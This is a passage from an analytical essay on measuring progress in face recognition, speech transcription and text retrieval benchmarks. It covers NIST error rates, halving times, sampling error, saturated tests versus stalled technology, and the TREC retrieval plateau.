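The photographs changed between 1997 and 2002. Grother, Quinn and Phillips argue that the two sets are still roughly comparable, because both have low resolution and a baseline algorithm performed similarly on them. The baseline comparison is the frozen-system check from the previous section, with only one system. They describe the whole fall from 1993 to 2010 as roughly three orders of magnitude (a thousandfold), but their figures give a factor of about 260 (79 ÷ 0.3). *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition* (Phillips, Grother and Micheals, 2011) repeats the thousandfold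 claim, but limits it to frontal photographs in studio-like lighting.

The two rows for 2002 show that a change of threshold can easily hide progress. At the same threshold, the miss rate halved between 2000 and 2002. But it was 20% in both years if the 2002 rate is taken at the stricter threshold, which allowed only a tenth as many false matches.

Changing the photographs can distort the calculated pace just as badly. In 2006, NIST also tested verification on high-resolution laboratory portraits, and the best miss rate was 0.8%, compared with 2.6% on visa photographs. Using the portrait figure for 2006 would give a 25-fold improvement from 2002 to 2006 and less than a threefold one from 2006 to 2010. On the visa photographs, the improvement was about eightfold in each period.

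The drop from 8% to 4.1% in the mugshot searches is doubtful for a similar reason. NEC led both rounds, and Grother and colleagues put the improvement in its algorithms at a factor of 1.4. The table shows a factor of nearly two, so something besides the software probably changed. In 2010, for instance, NIST gave the software every earlier photograph of each person, whereas the later comparison used only the most recent one.

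Results after 2018 need similar care. NIST (2021) found and removed profile views, tattoos of faces and other unsuitable images from its newer mugshot set, which lowered the miss rates of all algorithms.

### Comparing errors by ratio

NIST (2018) reported that about 5% of searches in its tests failed in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The failure rate fell by 1 percentage point in the first four years and by 3.8 points in the next four, so by this measure progress seems to have become about four times as fast. In relative terms, the rate fell by a factor of 1.25 in the first period and 20 in the second.

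Measuring improvement in percentage points shows how many failures an agency avoids, which helps it decide whether an upgrade is worth the money. It is a poor measure of pace, because an error rate cannot fall below zero. By 2018 the error rate was only 0.2%, so even a perfect system would have seemed like almost no further progress. If the rate had kept falling by 0.95 points a year, it would have become negative within three months.

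Changes to a test also affect ratios less than they affect differences in percentage points. If harder photographs double every system's miss rate, a fall from 4% to 0.2% becomes a fall from 8% to 0.4%. The factor is still 20, but the fall in percentage points has doubled. In practice, a harder test rarely affects all systems equally, as the speaker recognition tests showed, so using ratios only partly corrects for the change.

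At high error rates, the ratio of errors can understate progress. From 1993 to 1997, the miss rate fell by a factor of only 1.5, but the hit rate more than doubled, from 21% to 46%. One remedy is to compare the odds of a miss, meaning misses divided by hits, which fell from 3.8 to 1.2, a factor of 3.2. For error rates of a few per cent or less, odds and plain error rates give nearly the same answer, so the choice hardly matters for the search tests.

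### The halving time

A convenient way to express a ratio as a pace is the halving time, the time in which an error rate falls by half. If the rate falls by the same proportion every year, then

later error = earlier error × 2^(−elapsed years ÷ halving time).

Rearranging this gives

halving time = elapsed years ÷ log2(earlier error ÷ later error).

The logarithm gives the number of halvings. A fall from 8% to 1%, for example, is a factor of eight, or three halvings. If that fall takes six years, the halving time is two years.

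In the first period in NIST's summary, the error rate fell by a factor of 5 ÷ 4, or 1.25, over four years. Since log2(1.25) is 0.322, the halving time was 4 ÷ 0.322, or about 12.4 years, equivalent to a fall of 5% a year. In the second period, also four years, the error rate fell by a factor of 4 ÷ 0.2, or 20. Since log2(20) is 4.32, the halving time was 4 ÷ 4.32, or 0.93 years (about 11 months), equivalent to a fall of about 53% a year.

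The second result is much more reliable than the first because rounding affects it less. A published 5% could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%, and a published 4% anything from 3.5% to 4.5%. If the rate fell from 5.5% to 3.5% in the first period, the halving time is about 6 years. If it was 4.5% at both ends, it did not fall and the halving time is infinite. For the second period, the halving time stays between about 10 and 13 months.

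The 5% may also be for visa photographs rather than mugshots. In the 2010 round, the best miss rate was 5% on visa photographs and 8% on mugshots, and NIST's summary does not specify which type its figure is for. If so, the first period compares visa photographs with mugshots, and the 12.4-year figure reflects a change in the test as well as in the software.

NIST's summary uses the years of publication, but developers submitted the software for the two later rounds in October 2013 and June 2018, 56 months apart. With those dates and the more precise rates of 4.1% and 0.23%, the halving time is 13.5 months. This is a better estimate than 11 months because it comes from an exact repeat of one test and uses the time between the submissions rather than between the reports.

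### What changed after 2013

NIST attributes the faster progress to the industry's move to convolutional neural networks. These networks pass an image through many layers of small filters and learn from labelled photographs which filters help tell people apart. Grother and colleagues call the change a revolution, in contrast to the "evolution" of 2010 to 2013.

NIST tests the software as a black box, so its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) bases this explanation on discussions with developers. The test results fit the explanation well. At least 28 developers beat the best algorithm of 2013, which suggests that the improvement came from a method that spread through the industry rather than from one company's secret. The new software was also much better at handling poor lighting and turned heads, the problems that most research on these networks had tried to solve. By late 2018, a few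 algorithms could match a side view to a frontal photograph almost as accurately as the best software of 2010 had matched two frontal photographs.

However, the amount of training data also grew. NIST notes that early research trained the networks on photographs of around 10,000 people, and later work used around 10 million. The tests cannot separate the effect of the new method from that of the additional data. As in speaker recognition, much of the method's value may have been that it could use so much data.

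The change looks like a structural break, a lasting change in the rate of progress, but the exact repeat of the mugshot test provides only a starting point and an end point. The 13.5-month halving time is therefore an average over almost five years. Errors might have halved steadily throughout, or barely changed until 2015 and then fallen very quickly.

The earlier verification results show fast progress before the industry adopted neural networks. On the visa photographs, the halving time was 16 months from 2002 to 2006 and 15 months from 2006 to 2010. These figures come from a different task and easier photographs, so they cannot extend the search results backwards, but they are good evidence against treating 12.4 years as the normal halving time for face recognition before deep learning.

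### How the choices change the answer

The exact repeat of the 2013 test used the same photographs and database, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. For each operating point, the table compares the best algorithm of October 2013 with the best of June 2018, using results from Grother and colleagues.

| What counts as a miss | 2013 | 2018 | Improvement | Halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
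| Right person not among the top 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold | 13 months |
| Right person not the top candidate | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold | 13.5 months |
| Right person below the threshold, at 1 false positive in 100 searches | | | 9-fold | 18 months |
| Right person below the threshold, at 1 false positive in 1,000 searches | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold | 22 months |

Progress was fastest for investigators who look through a list of candidates, and slowest for largely automatic systems that can tolerate few false alarms. If each pace continued for ten years, errors in ranking the right person first would fall almost 500-fold, while errors at the strictest threshold would fall less than 50-fold. Grother and colleagues suggest that this gap may exist because much of the published research concentrates on whether the right person ranks first and ignores the strength of the match.

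**Database size** has a smaller effect. NIST's *Performance of Facial Recognition Software Continues to Improve*, on the 2013 round, reports that miss rates rose only 1.2-fold when the database grew from 160,000 to 1.6 million photographs. For the leading algorithm of June 2018, the miss rate on newer mugshots rose from 0.27% with 640,000 people to 0.45% with 12 million, which is about 1.5-fold for each tenfold increase. If both patterns applied to the old photographs at 12 million people, the miss rates would be about 4.8% for 2013 and 0.32% for 2018, and the halving time would be 14.4 months instead of 13.5.

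**Image type** matters more. NIST selected photographs for the original test set using a face detector from about 2009, which tended to exclude badly exposed ones. The newer set was less selective, and miss rates on it were about twice as high across most of the threshold range. Comparing the 2013 miss rate of 4.1% with the 0.45% on the newer photographs and larger database would give a halving time of nearly 18 months.

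Differences between kinds of photograph can be much larger. One of Microsoft's algorithms from late 2018 failed to put the right person first in 0.3% of mugshot searches, 1.1% of searches with webcam images and 3.3% of searches with "wild" photographs, such as press and amateur pictures. With a threshold that allowed one false positive in 100 searches, it missed the right person in 1.2%, 4.1% and 34.4% of searches, respectively. A halving time from mugshots is therefore weak evidence about how fast algorithms improve on photographs of people who are not posing.

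**The choice of developers** can affect the calculated rate the most. Four developers entered both the 2010 and 2013 rounds, and NIST found that they had cut their error rates by between 10% and almost 30%. One went from 8.9% to 6.4% in the 44 months between rounds, a halving time of 7.7 years. For a developer that improved by only 10%, the halving time is about 24 years. These figures are a better guide to the slow period than the 12.4 years from NIST's summary, because they follow the same developers.

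After 2013, the best result improved much faster than the results of NEC, which had been in the lead. On the original test, NEC's miss rate fell from 4.1% in 2013 to 1.4% for its best algorithm of June 2018, a halving time of three years. By then, Microsoft had taken the lead with 0.23%. A series of leading entries includes such changes of leader, and it also benefits from growth in the number of entrants. Eight organisations entered the search test in 2010, 16 in 2013 and 40 in the first half of 2018.

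In searches of 12 million people, NEC's miss rate fell in a single step from 3.20% in June 2018 to 0.31% in October, while the best results from Microsoft and the Chinese company Yitu did not improve. Calculated from these two results, NEC's halving time was 36 days. The leading rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.31%, a halving time of about seven months. NEC's figure reflects how quickly a company can catch up when better methods exist, and it greatly overstates the pace of progress at the frontier.

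The leading entry is the right choice for forecasting what the best technology can do. A supplier's own record is more relevant for forecasting what that supplier will deliver, although a jump like NEC's can make the record obsolete within months.

### Sampling error

Even on a fixed test, a measured error rate depends partly on which people happen to be in it. If the searches are independent, the standard error is

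standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the error rate and n is the number of searches. The 2013 test had 50,000 searches for people in the database, and the best algorithm missed 2,043. Its miss rate was therefore 4.1%, with a standard error of 0.09 percentage points. In 2018, about 114 misses remained, which gives 0.23% with a standard error of 0.02 points.

The absolute uncertainty is smaller in 2018 than in 2013, but the relative uncertainty is larger, and a halving time depends on relative changes. For small error rates, the relative standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of misses. It was about 2% in 2013 and 9% in 2018. Keeping the relative standard error at 10% requires about 100 misses, which takes roughly 2,400 searches at an error rate of 4.1% and 43,000 at 0.23%. A test of constant size therefore measures the rate of progress less precisely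 as systems improve.

Treating the two results as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 12.6 to 14.4 months for the halving time. The true interval is probably narrower, because both algorithms searched for the same people, and an unusually difficult selection would have raised both rates. The choice of operating point affects the estimate more than chance does, changing it from 13 months to 22.

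The formula assumes that each trial provides new information. That is reasonable for NIST's mugshot searches, in which each person appears as a search subject only once. It fails when a test uses many photographs of the same people, because some people are consistently harder to recognise than others. Suppose a test has ten photographs of each of 1,000 people, and the correlation between outcomes for the same person is 0.3. The 10,000 trials are then worth

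10,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2,700 independent trials.

At a miss rate of 2%, the standard error is 0.27 percentage points, almost twice the 0.14 that the simple formula gives. Grother, Quinn and Phillips warn that resampling individual comparisons as though they were independent is likely to understate the uncertainty in some cases. It is safer to resample by person, as Sadjadi and colleagues did with speakers in 2021.

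False match rates can look especially precise because every photograph takes part in thousands of comparisons. In one part of the 2002 test, which Phillips and colleagues describe, NIST divided the people into twelve separate groups of 3,000. For each group, it compared one photograph of each member with 6,000 photographs of 3,000 outsiders, producing 18 million comparisons from only 6,000 people. NIST then used the variation among the twelve groups to estimate how much one system's results might differ between places with different populations. Testing more groups would make that estimate more accurate but would not reduce the differences.

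## Telling a saturated test from a stalled technology

When error rates stop falling, either the technology has stopped improving or the test can no longer measure the improvement. These call for different forecasts, because a stalled technology may stay where it is for years, while scores on a saturated test don't show how fast the technology is improving. The best scores look the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs other evidence to tell which has happened.

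A test's error floor, the errors that no system can remove, slows measured progress long before stopping it. If a system's genuine errors halve every two years, but mistakes in the answer key add two percentage points to every system's measured error rate, that measured rate will fall by less than half every two years.

| Year | Genuine errors | Measured errors | Measured fall over two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
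| 0 | 8% | 10% | |
| 2 | 4% | 6% | 40% |
| 4 | 2% | 4% | 33% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 25% |
| 8 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 17% |

The measured scores give a halving time of 2.7 years at the start and 7.6 years at the end, although the technology improved at a constant pace. A real slowdown could produce the same scores. Speech transcription has gone through both a stall and a saturated test, and later work on the old recordings lets us tell them apart.

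### From read speech to meetings

NIST's chart of the lowest word error rates on increasingly difficult recordings also marks the range of human performance. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, reproduced a May 2009 version that puts human transcription error between 2% and 4% (IARPA, 2011).

The choice of task could greatly change how good the technology looked. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in summer 1996 the same speech recognition technology got less than 5% of words wrong on read speech and more than 45% wrong on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers.

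Pallett and colleagues report that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% in 1997 to 13.5% in 1998. In 2002 the research community began to move on to meetings. Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, explain that error rates on broadcasts had fallen to about six times the human rate, so researchers needed a harder problem. They add that evaluation becomes much more expensive as systems approach human accuracy, because ambiguities in the reference transcript then make up a disproportionate share of the errors, and reducing their effect takes very large test sets or meticulous transcripts. The organisers dropped the broadcast test while systems still had a lot of room to improve on it, so the end of a series is weak evidence that its test was saturated.

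Meetings were much harder to transcribe. With a microphone on each speaker's head, the best error rate was 32.7% in 2004, 25.9% in 2005, 24.2% in 2006 and 25.7% in 2007. With microphones on the table, it was 53.6%, 38.1%, 46.3% and 40.6% in the same four years. These rates are far too high for an error floor to explain the lack of progress after 2005. Either the technology had stalled or the new recordings each year were harder, and four rounds are too few to tell which.

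The record for telephone conversations is longer. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives error rates of 43% for 1995, 19.3% for 2000 and 15.2% for 2004, on different recordings. The one comparison with an unchanged older system comes from NIST (2000), in which the speech company Dragon's 1998 system got 30.0% of words wrong and the best new system got 25.4%. That difference implies that the error rate was halving every five to nine years, or more slowly if Dragon's system was not the best of 1998.

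The Rich Transcription rounds that NIST lists after 2004 cover only meetings, so its chart doesn't show what happened next on English telephone calls. Later results on the old test sets give some idea. By 2015, several laboratories could reach error rates of 12% to 14% on the Switchboard part of NIST's 2000 test with fairly simple neural networks. These rates can't be compared directly with the best 2004 result, 15.2%, because the 2004 recordings were harder. IBM's 2017 system had error rates of 5.5% on the Switchboard calls and 8.0% on the 2004 calls. If the same ratio held for the earlier networks, their 12% to 14% would correspond to 17% to 20% on the 2004 test, which is no better than that 2004 result. IBM's 2014 system, trained on only 262 hours of speech, had a Switchboard error rate of 10.4%, which would correspond to about 15%. The conversion is rough because the relative difficulty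 of the two tests varies between systems, but it suggests that accuracy on telephone calls improved little for most of a decade.

Progress then became much faster. On the Switchboard part of the 2000 test, the lowest error rate fell from 8.0% in May 2015 to 5.5% in March 2017, a rate that would halve it every 3.4 years. On the 2004 recordings, the error rate of IBM's systems fell from 15.2% in 2004 to about 8% in 2017 and 5.2% in 2021. Error rates could not have fallen by two thirds on the same recordings if the test had been saturated, so the flat years were a stall in the technology. Forecasters in 2008 did not have this evidence, but they could have noticed that systems still made several times as many errors as people.

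### The claim of human parity

In October 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professionals. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports results on both parts of NIST's 2000 test: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

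To measure human performance, the researchers added the recordings to a commercial transcription vendor's weekly work without comment. One person transcribed each short segment and another corrected the result. Their error rates were 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the system. The Switchboard part contains about 21,400 words, so the system made about 21 fewer word errors there. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) confirmed in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the differences were not statistically significant.

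IBM disputed the human figures. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three selected transcribers learn the conventions behind the reference transcripts and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system was close to the human rate on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but well above it on CallHome, at 10.3%.

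Stolcke and Droppo objected that IBM had used the test results to pick the best transcriber, and that its procedure involved 12 to 18 passes through the audio. The selection matters little for CallHome, where even the worst of IBM's three transcribers had an error rate of 7.8% after checking. Differences in care and context probably mattered more. IBM's transcribers could hear whole conversations, while Microsoft's got isolated segments from one side of the call and left out many more words.

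Other estimates of human error vary as widely. Xiong and colleagues traced the often-quoted human error rate of 4% to a "personal communication" with no supporting data. They also cited measurements from a 2003 test, on which the rate of disagreement between transcribers was 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription. The journal version of their paper, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, has a more cautious title and describes the human figure as a rate for commercial bulk transcription.

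IBM's other objection was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, so a system might do well because it has learned their voices. Stolcke and Droppo checked the four speakers who do not. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 7.5% on those four and 5.9% on the others. The human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, had almost the same gap, at 7.7% and 6.0%, so those four people were apparently harder to understand. This is decent evidence against a large effect from learned voices, but four speakers are too few to rule out a modest one.

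The choice of human baseline also determines when a forecast comes true. In 2015, Saon, Kuo and colleagues predicted from historical trends that systems would reach human accuracy on Switchboard within a decade. Systems matched Microsoft's measurement of human accuracy in less than two years. They had matched IBM's by 2021, when *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported an error rate of 4.3%, but that was still above the 4% human rate that the forecasters themselves had quoted. The table compares IBM's systems with the human rates that Tüske and colleagues cite.

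| Test recordings | IBM system, 2017 | IBM system, 2021 | Human transcribers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switchboard, 2000 | 5.5% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 10.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| NIST test of 2002 | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| NIST test of 2003 | 8.0% | 7.2% and 5.9% on its two parts | 4.5% |
| NIST test of 2004 | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.7% |

Tüske and colleagues describe their Switchboard result as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". They also give reasons to discount it: most of the speakers were in the training data, and the team tuned some settings on the 2000 test. The other rows are more informative because they show that the improvement was real and that people still did better on three of the five tests in 2021.

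### Correcting the answer key

A year later, the error rate on Switchboard fell by half without any improvement in speech recognition. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a professional linguist correct the reference transcripts by listening to the recordings. The linguist could consult four commercial human transcripts but saw no machine output. Most of the changes restored contractions, all of which an official script had expanded, for example by turning "I'm" into "I am". The researchers also changed the scoring rules, partly because the old ones could count one wrong contraction as two errors.

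They then rescored the output of Tüske and colleagues' system. Its error rate was 4.6% under the original rules, slightly more than the published 4.3%, and 2.3% with the new transcripts and rules. The corrected transcripts account for 1.7 points of the fall. Most of the rest comes from more lenient treatment of hesitations and of acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", which changes what counts as an error rather than correcting a mistake.

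Faria and colleagues also rescored five other systems, four of them commercial. The corrected transcripts lowered every system's error rate by between 1.7 and 2.4 points, although the original rates ranged from 4.4% to 12.2%. This fits an error floor, which should add a similar number of points for good and bad systems. Those points made up about 15% of the worst system's errors and 38% of the best system's. With the full set of changes, Amazon's service went from ahead of Microsoft's (8.3% to 8.6%) to behind it (5.0% to 4.5%). A forecaster who had read the original gap as a difference in ability would have been wrong about which service was better.

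The floor is at most the remaining 2.3%, because a system has achieved that error rate under the same rules. Human error rates do not set a floor. A system can make fewer mistakes than a typical transcriber because it does not tire or skip words, and it can be more accurate than its training data if the mistakes in those data are inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues note that most of their training transcripts came from quick transcription, the kind with 9.6% disagreement, yet their system did much better than that.

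The human baseline also changed again. Under the corrected scoring, two commercial human transcription services that label the speakers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. Two services without speaker labels had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, mostly because their transcribers left words out. Faria and colleagues therefore also calculated precision, the share of words in a transcript that are correct, which does not penalise omissions. All four human services scored between 97.2% and 97.5%, and the research system scored 98.1%.

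On these recordings, the research system was more accurate than ordinary commercial transcription. It had advantages that people lacked, including the official division of the audio into segments. The study did not repeat IBM's more careful human test under the new rules. If the corrected transcripts lowered the error rate of IBM's best transcriber by the same 1.7 to 2.4 points, that rate would be about 2.7% to 3.4%, still a little above the system's.

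The floor may also explain some of the slowdown after 2017. Between IBM's systems of 2017 and 2021, the halving time was about 12 years on Switchboard, 10 on the 2002 test and 7 on both CallHome and the 2004 test. Subtracting 1.7 points from both Switchboard scores reduces the Switchboard halving time to about 7.6 years, close to that of the harder recordings. But subtracting 2.4 points from the older score and 1.7 from the newer one increases it to 16 years. The result is too sensitive to the amounts subtracted to settle the question, and the only reliable method is to rescore both systems' original output. Progress probably did slow somewhat, because the halving time on CallHome was only four years between 2015 and 2017.

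### Face recognition since 2022

Face verification may now be where Switchboard was in 2021. At a NIST conference in April 2025, Brendan Klare of the face recognition vendor ROC asked whether error rates were still falling exponentially. His *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition* (Klare, 2025) compared the ten best algorithms from the previous three years with the ten best older ones, using NIST's public verification table as of 1 April 2025.

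| Photographs | Change in error rate over about three years | Approximate halving time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police mugshots | Largely unchanged | No measurable progress |
| Border kiosk | 1.3-fold reduction | 8 years |
| Visa photograph against border photograph | 1.5-fold reduction | 5 years |
| Face turned more than 45 degrees | More than 3-fold reduction | Less than 2 years |

Error rates on turned faces fell almost as fast as those in the mugshot searches of 2013 to 2018. If the technology itself had stalled, these error rates should have stalled too, so the mugshot verification test is most likely saturated at its current threshold.

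Klare has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He told agencies that dozens of suppliers now offer top accuracy, so agencies could choose on price, support and hardware instead. That advice helps a supplier that is not in first place. But the comparison covers many competitors and uses NIST's data, so anyone can repeat it.

Reports on NIST's separate search test fit his account reasonably well. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* described the improvements in February 2023 as incremental, with the vendor Idemia matching 99.88% of mugshots in a test with 12 million faces. In July 2024, Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported that match rates were still improving overall in verification and search, with mostly the same leaders. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report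 Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave NEC's miss rate as 0.15%. Idemia's was 0.12% the year before, but the difference doesn't show a decline because the figures come from different companies and may not share a threshold or database size.

The results from 2026 show a similar split. IDEMIA Public Security announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches. It also said that its errors in visa and border searches had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. If the two entries were a year apart, the halving time is 16 months or less. The announcement gives no such figure for mugshots. One company's improvement is weak evidence about the frontier, because a company can improve quickly by catching up with its rivals, as NEC did in 2018.

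A lack of competitors probably does not explain the flat mugshot scores. Neurotechnology, another vendor, counts 451 algorithms in NIST's current verification table, one from each developer. On an older page, it counted 267 vendors in the whole evaluation since 2017.

The causes of the remaining mugshot errors are less clear. Klare's candidates include wrong identity labels, poor photographs, lookalikes and identical twins. NIST has found some of these problems before. In 2019, it switched to a mugshot set with much more reliable identity labels, and miss rates were substantially lower. When it later removed unusable images from its search test, the miss rate fell more for databases that hold only a recent photograph of each person than for those that hold all of a person's photographs. This reversed NIST's finding about which kind of database gives better accuracy.

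Twins are a different problem, because their labels are correct. NIST (2022) has tested whether algorithms can tell them apart. If two people look the same in a photograph, a system must either accept both or set a threshold so strict that it also rejects some genuine matches. Klare suggests that agencies may have to separate twins using other information, such as records.

### Five checks on a flat series

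Each of the following checks can distinguish a saturated test from a stalled technology, but none is conclusive alone.

| Check | Result that points to saturation | Result that points to a stall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect shared errors | Leading systems fail on the same items | Different systems fail on different items |
| Relabel a sample | Many failures come from wrong labels or unusable inputs | The labels are right and the inputs usable |
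| Measure people again | Careful people do no better than the systems | People make far fewer errors |
| Tighten the operating point | Newer systems do better than older ones | Old and new systems remain level |
| Compare easy and hard subsets | Errors still fall on the hard subset | Errors are flat on both |

When different systems fail on the same items, the test may be saturated. Suppose two algorithms each miss 2,000 out of a million matching pairs of photographs. If their errors were independent, they would share only about four. If they share 1,500, something about those pairs is causing the failures. In speech recognition, Stolcke and Droppo found that error rates for people and for Microsoft's system were correlated across speakers, at 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. People and the system also tended to get the same short words wrong. When the researchers showed conference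 visitors pairs of faulty transcripts, one human and one from the system, the visitors picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is close to chance. Shared errors can still be avoidable, because systems with similar designs and training data may have the same weakness. If each system fails on different items, at least one system can already handle most of them, so there is still room to improve on the test.

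**Relabelling.** People who have not seen the systems' answers should re-examine a random sample of the shared failures. If 120 out of 200 have wrong labels or unusable inputs, the estimated share is 60%, give or take 7 percentage points. They should also re-examine some items that the systems were marked as getting right, since a wrong label can make a mistake count as correct. Small inconsistencies can matter too. In one of IBM's test sets from 2004, Saon and colleagues reduced the error rate from 8.0% to 7.1% by removing the full stops from abbreviations such as "T. V." in both the transcripts and the system's output.

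To compare systems with people, an evaluation needs to give both the same recordings, context and scoring rules, and it should report the spread between individuals as well as the best human score. The parity dispute shows how much the instructions matter. A large human lead is strong evidence that systems can still improve on the test, but a tie is weaker evidence of saturation, because systems can go on to do better than people.

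NIST's verification results typically allow one false match in 100,000 or in a million comparisons. Klare proposes one in 10 million or 100 million. The mugshot searches already use a far stricter threshold. They allow three false positives per thousand searches of 1.6 million people, or roughly two false matches per billion comparisons. In these searches, errors were still falling in 2025 and the ten best algorithms differed much more than in verification. Stricter verification tests would need a lot of data. To observe about 100 false matches at a rate of one in 100 million, NIST would need 10 billion comparisons, which is every possible pairing of one photograph each from about 141,000 people.

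Comparing progress on easy and hard subsets is the easiest check, because published tables often contain the necessary results. The subsets should have been part of the test from the start, since a forecaster who searches through dozens of them afterwards will probably find one that is improving. It also helps if the hard subset matters in practice. Progress on turned faces matters much more for surveillance cameras than for passport photographs, where an agency may see no further benefit even though the technology is still improving.

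For mugshot verification, the last two checks suggest the test is saturated. The first two would show how much of the remaining error is irreducible, but only NIST can run them because it holds the photographs. Klare asked NIST to examine the remaining errors and share the findings with developers.

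## Judging a long plateau in text retrieval

Text retrieval plateaued for much longer than speech transcription did. In ad hoc retrieval, TREC's original main task, scores roughly doubled between 1992 and 1998 and then rose little, if at all, for about twenty years. Neural networks pretrained on large amounts of general text ended the plateau in 2019. The old documents, questions and answer keys still exist, so researchers have been able to check what the plateau meant.

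### How pooling produces an answer key

TREC's assessors judge only a pool of highly ranked documents. TREC-8, the last main ad hoc round, had about 525,000 documents, mostly newspaper articles, and 50 questions, which TREC calls topics. Judging every document for every topic would have taken 26 million decisions, but NIST's assessors made only 86,830 (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022, *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*).

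The 41 participants submitted 129 runs, each containing one system's ranked lists of documents for all the topics. For each topic, NIST pooled the first 100 documents from 71 of the runs. Those 7,100 entries included only about 1,740 different documents, so the systems' lists overlapped heavily. More than 99% of the collection was outside the pool for any one topic.

Those unjudged documents can lower a new kind of system's score. Suppose a topic has five relevant documents and the assessor saw only four. A new system ranks all five at the top, with the unseen one first. Its average precision should be 1, but when calculated from the assessor's judgments it is (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) ÷ 4, or 0.68. This bias could grow as new systems became less like those of the 1990s, making real progress look like a plateau.

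Deep pools and manual runs, in which a person helps with the search, reduce the risk. Nearly a quarter of the 4,728 relevant documents in the TREC-8 answer key came only from manual runs.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) measured how much disagreements between assessors change the ranking of systems. The overlap between assessors was only 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025). The system rankings were still very similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, so 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order.

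### The doubling from 1992 to 1998

Raw scores are a poor guide to TREC's early progress because the topics kept changing. Short topics give a system less information, and the average topic length fell from 107 words in the first year to 16 in the fourth before rising to 58 in the seventh.

Researchers at Cornell University got around this with their SMART system. They took the version they had entered in each of the first seven conferences and ran all seven on every year's topics, a much larger exercise than the frozen-system reruns in speaker recognition.

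Voorhees and Harman, in *The Text Retrieval Conferences (TRECs)*, report that retrieval effectiveness about doubled. A system that found three relevant documents in its top ten in 1992 would probably have found six in 1998. They consider the SMART system representative because other leading systems had comparable scores.

Cornell's researchers could study the answers to old topics while they built new versions, which gave later versions an advantage on those topics. But they had no answers for the 1998 topics when they built the 1998 version, and it still did much better on them than the 1992 version, so tuning to old answers cannot explain the whole gain.

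Some of the doubling was probably recovery from a rushed start. Before TREC, researchers had tested their systems on a few megabytes of text, and TREC gave them about two gigabytes. Most groups spent the first round rebuilding their software to handle that much text, and Voorhees and Harman call that year's results very preliminary.

Two techniques that spread through the field explain much of the remaining progress. The first was better weighting of words, especially a formula called BM25, which a group at City University in London had developed by 1994. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, describe it in detail. BM25 adds up a contribution from each query word that appears in a document. With a common setting, and for a document of average length, the contribution is

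rarity of the word × 2.2 × count ÷ (count + 1.2).

A word that appears once contributes its rarity weight. Ten appearances contribute only 1.96 times that weight, so a document cannot reach the top just by repeating one word. The full formula also corrects for document length.

The second technique was automatic query expansion. The system runs the query once, assumes that the top documents are relevant, adds characteristic words from them to the query and searches again. This often finds documents that use different words for the same subject, but it can make results worse if the first documents are off topic.

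Extrapolating the doubling directly would be a mistake, because the number of relevant documents in the top ten cannot double again from six to twelve. The number of irrelevant documents in the top ten fell from seven to four in six years, which gives a halving time of about 7.4 years.

Progress was already flattening by 1998. Harman and Buckley (2009), in *Overview of the Reliable Information Access Workshop*, attribute this to researchers moving some of their effort to new tasks, such as web search and searching across languages, and running out of ideas that helped on most topics. A new technique would typically improve results on some topics and harm them on others, leaving the average unchanged.

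### A decade of gains that did not add up

After 1999, the evidence on ad hoc retrieval came mostly from research papers that reused old TREC collections. Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, analysed results published between 1998 and 2008. Many papers reported gains, often statistically significant, but the group found little evidence that the technology had improved.

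*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a short workshop paper by the same researchers (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), covers 108 papers from two leading conferences. Only three of them reported an ad hoc score above that of the best automatic run from the original TREC round, even though later researchers could tune their systems using the answers, which the original entrants did not have.

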